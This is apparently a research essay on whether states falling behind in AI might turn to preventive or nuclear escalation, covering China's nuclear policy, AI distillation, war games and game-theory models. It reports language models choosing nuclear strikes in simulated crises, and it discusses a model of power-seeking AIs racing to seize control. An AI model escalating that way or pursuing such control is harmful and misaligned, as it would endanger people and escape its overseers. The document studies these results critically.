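A government that fears an attack on its leaders or their communications can give others advance permission to fire. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. Such permission makes attacking the leadership less useful to an enemy, but it also allows more people to start a nuclear war. If ten commanders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of firing wrongly in a crisis, the chance of at least one doing so would be almost 10 per cent.

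A government that did not trust its commanders, or expected an attack to kill them too, could rely on a machine to launch its weapons. The Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues cite Michael Horowitz and James Johnson, who have both written about the possibility that governments will delegate launch decisions to AI. Drawing on Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), they suggest that automation might appeal particularly to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would automate launches to make sure that its weapons still fired after an attack, whatever effect this had on bargaining beforehand.

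AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch decisions to a machine. Nobody has training data from a nuclear war, opponents could manipulate the data an AI system relied on, and political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders may be the least willing. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

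A US law for the 2025 financial year also makes it policy to keep a human involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use them. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the Chinese commitment a valuable first step and report that AI in nuclear operations is not a current priority for the Pentagon. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would respect such a limit.

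AI Frontiers makes a good case that leaders will not let an AI system decide when to start a nuclear war. But Eisenhower delegated part of that decision in case he was killed or could not be reached. A leader who feared a disarming strike could do something similar with a system that stayed off in peacetime and could fire only after it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the government. In theory, the leader would keep control while alive. But if the system mistook an earthquake and a communications failure for an attack, its launch would be the first use of nuclear weapons.

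### China's no-first-use policy

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. For most of that period it was far weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union, so a weak state does not always plan for nuclear first use. China's nuclear operational doctrine outlines plans only for retaliatory strikes. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019), which draws on Chinese-language sources and interviews with members of China's strategic community, found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. That doubt is a more concrete reason for restraint than the promise, and would discourage leaders from even limited use.

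Outsiders cannot verify such a promise, and some doubt it. Katzke and Futerman point to China's nuclear build-up, although a larger arsenal also makes it easier to retaliate after an attack, as the policy requires. A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as first use. Chinese strategists have debated whether the promise would still apply if an enemy destroyed Chinese nuclear weapons with conventional ones. A cyberattack that disabled China's nuclear command network would raise the same question, with less visible evidence of what had happened. Talmadge thinks China might resort to limited nuclear use despite the policy if it believed its deterrent was in danger.

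The combination of American and Chinese beliefs about escalation could also raise the risk of nuclear use. According to Cunningham and Fravel, Chinese strategists are confident that a conventional war would not become nuclear, while American decision-makers are more confident that they could keep a nuclear war limited. Chinese leaders might therefore accept a conventional war too readily, and American leaders might be too willing to threaten limited nuclear use or to attack targets connected with China's arsenal.

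Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war or should ever fight one, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such statements are easy to make, but China has backed its promise not to use nuclear weapons first by keeping most of its warheads in storage and accepting that it would have to absorb the first blow. It could accept that risk while it expected enough weapons to survive. If American AI put their survival in doubt, China could keep its promise and hide its weapons better, move to launch on warning, or decide that waiting had become too dangerous.

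## What a lagging state can do short of escalation

A leader who fears a rival's AI has to compare using force with the alternatives. The state could make its nuclear weapons harder to find and destroy, narrow the gap in AI, or negotiate. These measures would do far less harm than a war, but several take years, and the leader may not have that long.

### Protecting the deterrent

The quickest measures use weapons the state already has. Its forces can keep mobile launchers in tunnels, move them at random and mix them with decoys. If a country has 100 launchers and builds two convincing decoys for each, an attacker has to follow 300 vehicles, and the decoys need no missiles or warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, argue that China's tunnels, spread over vast mountain areas, already make it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent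 all retaliation. "Impossible" may be too strong if AI lets an attacker watch tunnel entrances, but the attacker would have to watch all of them.

Adding warheads is slower and helps less than it might seem. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of China's 620 warheads, 31 would survive. If better tracking halved the surviving share to 2.5 per cent, China would need 1,240 warheads for 31 to survive. The attacker might improve its tracking that much with new software, while China would need more than six years to build the extra 620 warheads at 100 a year. Decoys and tunnels raise the surviving share, so they are probably a better answer to AI that finds launchers. Extra warheads work better against missile defence, because the defender needs several interceptors for each one.

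A state can also build weapons that bypass missile defences, as Russia has done with its Poseidon torpedo. Russia announced a test of Poseidon on 29 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). One submarine that can carry it, the Belgorod, has been in service since 2022. Russia began building another, the Khabarovsk, in 2014, and it can carry up to six of the torpedoes, according to Belkin's *Носитель российского "оружия Судного дня" отправился в море* (2026). Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) describes its sea trials in August 2026. Specialists quoted in Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026) expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before the end of the decade.

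*Signal and Substance*, from the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, casts doubt on Russia's claims about Poseidon's speed and ability to evade defences. Even if the torpedo works as Russia claims, it is a poor answer to AI that can track submarines, because it is carried by submarines and an attacker would have only two more of them to find.

New weapons also tend to arrive late. Russia meant to introduce its Sarmat intercontinental missile in 2018 but was still testing it in 2026, after the manufacturing delays and test failures described in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Putting more warheads on existing missiles is quicker, and Grey Dynamics expects Russia to do so now that New START has expired. But the extra warheads make each missile a more valuable target.

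### China's nuclear build-up

According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has more than twice as many. In March 2020 it began building 320 silos for intercontinental missiles, spread across three fields in its northern deserts, and it is adding 30 silos elsewhere for an older type of missile. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each desert silo would use 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed.

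In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has since stopped repeating that figure. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) says that the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 as production slowed, but still forecasts more than 1,000 by 2030. China would have to return almost to its earlier growth rate of about 100 warheads a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030.

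Some analysts expect China's nuclear buildup to go faster. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. Older American estimates were too high. Kristensen and colleagues recall that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

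The number of silos also overstates how many missiles China can fire today. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they may have missed it, and they think the silo fields may be some years from full operation. Corruption left some silos with lids that did not work properly. China probably has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads, and the reactors that could supply more plutonium are behind schedule, although Zhang considers this a weaker constraint than many people assume.

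Specialists disagree about the purpose of China's nuclear build-up. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always based the size of its arsenal on its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and worried that American missile defences and precision weapons could leave them unable to retaliate. In 2015–16 they decided how large the new force would be.

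Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that military threats are the main reason for China's nuclear expansion. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan launched a missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Silos are also an expensive way to beat missile defence. If American weapons were the cause, China could have said so and put pressure on Washington, but when foreign researchers found the silos, Chinese state media called them windmills. Zhao thinks Xi wants a larger arsenal to make the United States accept China as an equal and treat it with more restraint.

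If Zhang is right, the silence is harder to explain, but silos do make a disarming strike more difficult, as Zhao accepts. Both explanations could be true, and Kristensen and colleagues list protection against a first strike, missile defence and national prestige among several probable motives. Some American officials suspect that China wants parity with the United States, though even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

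AI was probably not the original cause of China's nuclear build-up. China's leaders set its scale years before the current race in AI models, and construction of the silos began more than two years before ChatGPT was released. But AI could affect how far the build-up goes. According to Zhang, China would respond to American AI that threatened its missiles. Semafor reported in 2026 that Zhao sees the build-up as driven largely by a belief that apparent Chinese weakness invites American assertiveness. If he is right, China might also respond to an American AI lead that did not threaten its missiles, because the lead would make China look weak.

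### Catching up in AI

A company can narrow the gap in AI through a technique called distillation. It sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies until it gives similar answers. This saves much of the expensive work of discovering how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies listed the American models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They believed the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel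 agencies warn* (2026).

Paganini (2026) notes in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that distillation is a legitimate and widely used technique. American companies object mainly to rivals using it on their models without permission. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property.

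Distillation works only if the follower can query the leader's model. If an American company built a much stronger system and kept it for internal use, Chinese companies could not distil it. China would lose this way of catching up just when it most feared being left behind, and would have to rely more on its own research or on stealing the model.

Spies can also steal methods. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that in 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme a year or two, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. A state that steals AI methods likewise still needs computing power. It can get banned chips through intermediaries in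 other countries, but only at a limited rate. If smugglers delivered 5,000 chips a month, they would need 20 months to supply a cluster of 100,000, and the leading companies would be buying better chips by then.

A "fast follower" lets its rival pay for the discoveries, then copies them and tries to put them to use sooner. Suppose the leading state develops a new military AI in January 2028 and needs three years to get it into service. A follower that is seven months behind but needs only two years would have it in service in August 2030, five months before the leader. The plan fails if the technology needs little adaptation. If the leader instead developed a cyberweapon in January 2028 and could use it within three months, the weapon would be ready by April, four months before the follower had developed one.

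The strategy also depends on the follower's armed forces absorbing new technology faster than the leader's, and China's may not. U.S. Department of Defense analysts report that corruption investigations have removed dozens of Chinese generals, although they think the purge could eventually make the armed forces more effective.

### Bargaining from behind

A lagging state can ask for limits on military AI or for a share of the benefits. It has the most bargaining power early on, while its rival still fears what it could do.

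Limits on military AI are difficult to verify. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to be worth including, but Russian ones probably are not, so Russia might have to accept rules that others had written.

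The weaker side may also have more to lose from inspections, because a country that protects a few hundred warheads by hiding them gives away more by being open than a country with thousands. This may be one reason China shows little interest in nuclear arms control. It suspended talks with the United States in 2024 and has cited American policy on Taiwan as a reason not to discuss reducing nuclear risk. Zhao reports that Chinese officials want the political relationship to improve first. Perry World House is more hopeful about arms control for AI, because armed forces adopt the technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain useful for years.

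The leading state could break a promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, for example by switching off a rival's access to its models. A lagging state would therefore want something it could keep, such as chips or a copy of the model, but these are what the leading state would be most reluctant to give.

If bargaining fails, the state can still accept a weaker position. In the 1980s Soviet commanders worried that they were falling behind the United States in computers and precision weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, negotiated arms cuts and let the Soviet Union's eastern European allies go without a fight. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so retreat did not expose it to invasion. A leader who thought AI was about to make the country's nuclear weapons useless would have less reason to consider retreat safe.

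### How much time there is

The periods in this table are rough, and the last three depend heavily on how hard a government is willing to work.

| Measure | Time before it helps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse forces and raise alert levels | Days | American forces did so within days in October 1962 |
| Distil a released model | Months | Chinese models trail by an average of seven months |
| Dig tunnels and build decoys | Months to years | Tunnelling at one Chinese silo field began in early 2025 and continued in March 2026 |
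| Negotiate a treaty | One to several years | New START took about a year to negotiate and ten months to enter into force |
| Add 400 warheads | About four years | China's earlier rate of 100 a year |
| Build large silo fields | More than six years | China began in March 2020 and has not finished |
| Field a new kind of weapon and its submarine | Twelve years or more | Russia began the Khabarovsk in 2014 |

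Suppose a government expects its rival to be able to disarm it in five years. It is too late to start a new class of submarine or a large silo field. If the government spends a year arguing about the forecast, it will have barely enough time to add 400 warheads. If new evidence then suggests that only one year remains, it can still raise alert levels, distil any AI models it can access, build some decoys and perhaps sign a simple agreement. A sudden change in the forecast can therefore remove several options at once, even if the rival's armed forces have not changed.

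Pimpale estimates that a leading state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. That would give a lagging state time for many of these measures, especially if it began before the lead was large. China has been building since 2020, and it can use AI to speed up its own engineering. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year, which would leave very little time, but the leading state would still have to use it to build sensors and interceptors. The lagging state would probably run out of time first in command and control, and more warheads would not help if the order to fire them could not get through.

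A lagging state would run out of peaceful ways to stay secure only if its rival's abilities outpaced its efforts to hide its forces and repair its networks, it could no longer copy the rival's AI, and negotiation had failed or would take too long. China does not appear close to that point. Its models are months behind the leaders' models, it can still copy those that are released, and its arsenal has grown since the AI race began.

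Some of the peaceful measures create dangers. China's build-up added to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, and Perry World House counts those doubts among the obstacles to extending New START. An American response could then give China a reason to build more. But Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it and less likely to overreact.

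Espionage is harder to interpret. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called Chinese methods of taking American AI "inherently escalatory". That seems exaggerated for distillation, which involves asking a model questions. It is more convincing for break-ins, because the US Department of Defense warns that access gained for spying can later be used for an attack. An American company that found an intruder in its data centre might not know whether the intruder meant to copy a model or destroy it.

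The fastest measures are often the most alarming to a rival. A new silo field takes years to build, and a rival can follow its construction by satellite. A government with only weeks left would have to disperse its launchers, fit warheads to its missiles or prepare to launch on warning, any of which its rival could mistake for preparations to attack.

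## What war games, simulations and models of the AI race show

No state has yet had to decide whether to attack because a rival was pulling ahead in AI, so researchers study hypothetical cases. Some ask people or language models to play the leaders in an imagined crisis. Others reduce the race to a few choices and work out which ones a rational government would make.

### Exercises about the AI race

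The most direct evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that there are typically four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States, and compete for researchers, computing power and data. The game's developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". They said this concern had been rising over time.

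The developers drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over about four years, but "sometimes" doesn't give the rate at which lagging teams attacked. Nobody ran matched sets of games in which, for example, the lagging team had a secure nuclear arsenal in one set and a vulnerable one in the other. The game shows that people playing the lagging state consider attacking and occasionally choose to, but it can't show how often a real government would. The facilitators also saw that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI down without stopping it and made the game less stable, which is another reason to doubt that a war over Taiwan's chip plants would settle the race.

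RAND's Day After AGI exercises are closer to a real government meeting. Participants act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the participants diagnose a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president. RAND ran one scenario, about rogue AI, four times.

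Another scenario, Two Moonshots, has more bearing on a lagging state. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

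"Aggressive" need not mean military, and the participants were advising the American government, which currently leads. But people who had read the same scenario disagreed because they had different beliefs about the technology. If Chinese officials were divided in the same way, China's response to an American lead might depend heavily on which of them the leader listened to.

### People in nuclear crises

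Few researchers had tested the claim that AI makes nuclear crises less stable, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes war games played by people with at least ten years' experience in national security. The best evidence from a large game with human players concerns cyberweapons, which pose a similar problem. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 groups, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina.

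Each group led a nuclear-armed state and wrote a plan for responding to a crisis. Some groups had a cyberweapon that could break into the rival's nuclear command network, some had a vulnerable network of their own, some had both and some had neither. The 29 groups with a vulnerable network and no cyberweapon most resembled a lagging state.

Schneider and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about the technology would make players strike early or hold back, and whether certainty would encourage them to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of their own weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to strike first. In the game's first scenario, 39 of the 115 groups put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used a nuclear weapon. The greater danger came from players who were too confident in their cyberweapon and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's forces. Vulnerability had a less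 direct effect, which was to encourage players to delegate or automate the decision to launch.

This is fairly reassuring about a frightened state but less so about a confident one. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that war games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have. If so, the absence of nuclear use in that first scenario is stronger evidence of restraint. But the groups faced a crisis in which their networks were already vulnerable, not a forecast that their whole arsenal would become useless in three years. The game therefore tested the motive for pre-emption much better than the motive for prevention.

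### Language models in place of leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used language models as war game players instead of people, who are expensive to recruit and rarely play the same game twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. One country had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had a larger army and 347 warheads. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

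Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Eleven of those 12 ended in an outright victory, and six were over well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in only one game out of six and lost all four games it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. In one of them it held back for 18 turns, then on turn 19 of 20 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited".

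A losing player facing a deadline gains nothing by waiting, much like a government that expects its rival to have superintelligence by a certain date. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. In one deadline scenario, each player read in its instructions that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, players read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these instructions as much as to the deadline.

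A scenario about rare minerals is probably the clearest test of whether the deadline or the story drove escalation, and it is also the scenario most like an AI race. It had a 15-turn deadline and no threat of attack or conquest, but players were told that the winner would take everything and lead in technology for a generation. GPT-5.2's most extreme choice was a limited nuclear strike in one game and a series of strikes in the other. It never went beyond a limited strike in games without a deadline, and it went beyond a series of strikes in most of the more frightening scenarios. This suggests that the deadline and the story both mattered, although two games are very few. In the same scenario, Gemini threatened to destroy its opponent's cities on the last turn and declared, "We will not accept a future of obsolescence".

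Two other scenarios featured a rising power and a declining one. Payne found that in every game based on them, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it appears, because the declining power's instructions said that appearing weak would speed up its decline. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against other models in these scenarios without going beyond a single limited nuclear strike.

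#### How the rules rewarded escalation

Territory moved towards whichever player chose the more extreme action, and a player with a large enough territorial lead won immediately. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. A real leading state might make the same mistake about a lagging one, but it would not automatically lose territory when its rival made a more frightening threat.

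An all-out nuclear attack could also win, unless both players launched one on the same turn. Concessions could only lose ground, and no model chose any of the eight available. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time. Given these rules, this figure is weak evidence of how often a real government would back down.

Newspapers gave most attention to the finding that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. That figure seems to count every choice ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that are only threats. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says more cautiously that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which a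 rule simulating accidents turned into an all-out attack.

#### Why the models are weak evidence about leaders

League and Dawson ran a smaller experiment that makes Payne's results look less general. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

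A modest improvement in Red's arsenal did not cause a war, but an instruction to win did. League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether their results differ from Payne's because their players had no set goals or because they had no menu of moves. The experiment suggests that the goals of a lagging state's leaders may matter more than the exact military balance. But fear of a rival's AI could change a real leader's goals.

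Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models but very little about people. The models learned from the work of strategists, who discuss threats and resolve at length but write much less about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. They also learned from governments' public statements, which exaggerate leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and few records of those meetings would have been available for training.

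In a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, models and national security experts faced the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded. Models also have no family at risk in a war, and Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear. He adds that the taboo may be weaker in people than it looks, because no great-power crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

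RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes later work that combined model simulations with tabletop exercises. Nuclear use was most plausible when a threat was critical but not existential, and it was usually limited. This is surprising because most theories of deterrence expect leaders to use nuclear weapons only when survival is at stake. If the result held for people, a lagging state might be dangerous before its rival could disarm it. This finding needs much more testing with human players before anyone relies on it.

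Language models can help researchers find which features of a game change its outcome, because the game is easy to repeat with one thing altered at a time. Payne's deadlines are therefore worth testing on people. AI Frontiers objects that studies like Payne's assume a leader would hand the decision to a machine or follow its advice against the leader's own judgement. That is a good reason not to treat these studies as forecasts of AI starting a war, but researchers can still use them to form hypotheses about leaders.

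### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which two countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating. Acceleration means spending less effort on reducing risks. One country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B* from using the technology later. Acceleration improves a country's chance of being first but produces a more dangerous AGI.

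In a simplified version with invented numbers, *A* is 10 and *B* is 4. Two countries that make the same choice have an equal chance of winning, and a country that accelerates alone is certain to win. If the winner accelerated, both countries also lose *C* because the AGI is more dangerous.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Country's payoff if *C* = 2 | Country's payoff if *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
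| Baseline | Baseline | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 8 | 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 2 | 0 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When *C* is 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 7 by holding back. When *C* is 4, a country does better at the baseline pace if its rival also holds back, but still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates. Restraint can then last if each side trusts the other. The change happens when *C* passes 3, which is half the difference between coming first and coming second.

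Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries tend to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration, and that higher risks make cooperation more stable but do not guarantee it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the simplified version, restraint is rational only if both governments think the shared danger is large and each expects the other to hold back.

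The RAND model doesn't let either country attack, so it cannot show when a lagging state would. It also has no real lagging state, because the two countries begin as equals, know the same things and move at the same time. The payoffs would also make war look pointless, because Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, so the country that comes second still gains from the technology. A government that expected its rival's AGI to leave it defenceless would put *B* far below zero. If it valued war at −10 and *C* were 2, it would prefer war to certain defeat in the race once *B* fell below −8.

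### Models that allow an attack

Philip Root, also at RAND, includes hostile moves in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which models the United States and China through a series of games. In the first game, both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. The logic is the same as in the other prisoner's dilemma. A country gets ahead by sabotaging a cooperative rival and falls behind if it leaves a hostile one alone.

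Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each intensifies competition and makes the situation less stable. This is unexpected for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating later. The threat of punishment would be weaker if one breakthrough or strike could leave a player unable to carry it out. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

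Root's games can help explain why a state might attack, which the simpler RAND model can't. But their results follow from the payoffs they assume, and no government has published how it values superintelligence or a war to prevent it. Like the bargaining model, the games also treat each country as a single player, so they leave out leaders' private reasons for war.

Timing matters most in a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. The players are independent, power-seeking AIs, and in the basic version the first one attacks while the second tries to defend itself. The attack succeeds if

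attack time < lag time + defence time.

Attack time and defence time are each measured from when the AI concerned is ready to act, so the second AI can make up for its late start only by defending itself faster than the first can attack. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days. Under their illustrative probabilities, the chance that a single AI ends up in control is at least 92 per cent.

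The rule, applied loosely to states, gives very different results for different weapons. If the lag is seven months and the leading state needs 24 months to prepare a disarming strike, the lagging state is safe if it can prepare its defences in less than 17 months. If the leading state can prepare a cyberweapon in three months, it can attack before the lagging state reaches the same level of AI. But the lagging state can dig tunnels and repair its networks now, without waiting for better AI, so the model probably makes its position look worse than it is.

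Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later relax the fixed roles, so that the trailing AI can attack as well as defend. If both AIs need the same time to prepare an attack, the trailing AI will still be too late. To attack first, it has to prepare faster than the leader by more than the lag between them. If it starts seven months behind a leader that needs 24 months, it has to be ready in less than 17 months.

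Unlike a new AI, a nuclear-armed state already has weapons and could attack at any time before the leading state is ready. The model also assumes that players attack as soon as they can and cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. It can therefore help estimate how long a lagging state has to act, but not whether its leaders would choose to attack.

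## When escalation becomes likely

A government with time to attack its rival still needs a reason to do it. In a study RAND later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash set out the most complete framework for judging when a government would have such a reason. They consider the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

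### The four variables

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever develops it first. A lagging state can hope to catch up if the shift in power is slow, or to get through it if it is brief.

Clark (2025) concludes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, that the likelihood of escalation depends largely on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spreads as slowly as most technologies have, a state that is behind will feel that it has time. If AI improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly, preventive attacks become more likely.

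The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects the shift to be smaller than many people fear. He argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on the French and British failing to notice in time where the main attack was coming. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. An AGI's speed would also help less than it seems to, because enemy fire would quickly destroy its drones and other equipment, and it could fight only as fast as factories replaced them. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of speed will arrive well before AGI, so an advanced army without AGI would not be far behind one that had it.

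This argument is strong for a long land war, where both sides have time to adapt, but weaker for a sudden cyberattack. Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. However, he argues that an AGI has no reliable way into a network that its owners have physically separated from all others. Such separation protects a well-run nuclear command system better than it protects a power grid.

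The chance that an attack would work depends partly on how developers reach AGI. Ever-larger training runs may depend on a few huge data centres, and destroying those could delay the project considerably. An attacker would have much less to aim at if developers got there through a better algorithm. The lagging state may not know which approach its rival is relying on.

An attack risks retaliation and a wider war. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and believed they could prevent this without starting a general war. That belief is hard to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons, because a general war could destroy the state the attack was meant to save.

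Leaders also have to consider what the rival would do with its new power. In the RAND framework, they might think conflict inevitable because they expect either a war or excessive demands backed by threats. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, so China has some reason to expect the worst. But he distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that allows victory with almost no losses. Even if the United States were sure to win a confrontation with China, it could well decide to leave China alone, because it might lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth and put some American cities at risk.

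China's leaders could not be sure of that, because a durable American lead would outlast any one president. Their uncertainty might still help keep the peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, considers it more realistic to expect rivals to be unsure about American power and intentions than to be convinced of the worst. This uncertainty makes it easier to keep a rival's concern below the level at which it would start a preventive war.

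The variables can be combined in a simple formula. Let *L* be what a state would lose if its rival exploited the shift in power, *e* the chance that the rival would exploit it, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent the shift, and *K* the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

*q* × *e* × *L* > *K*.

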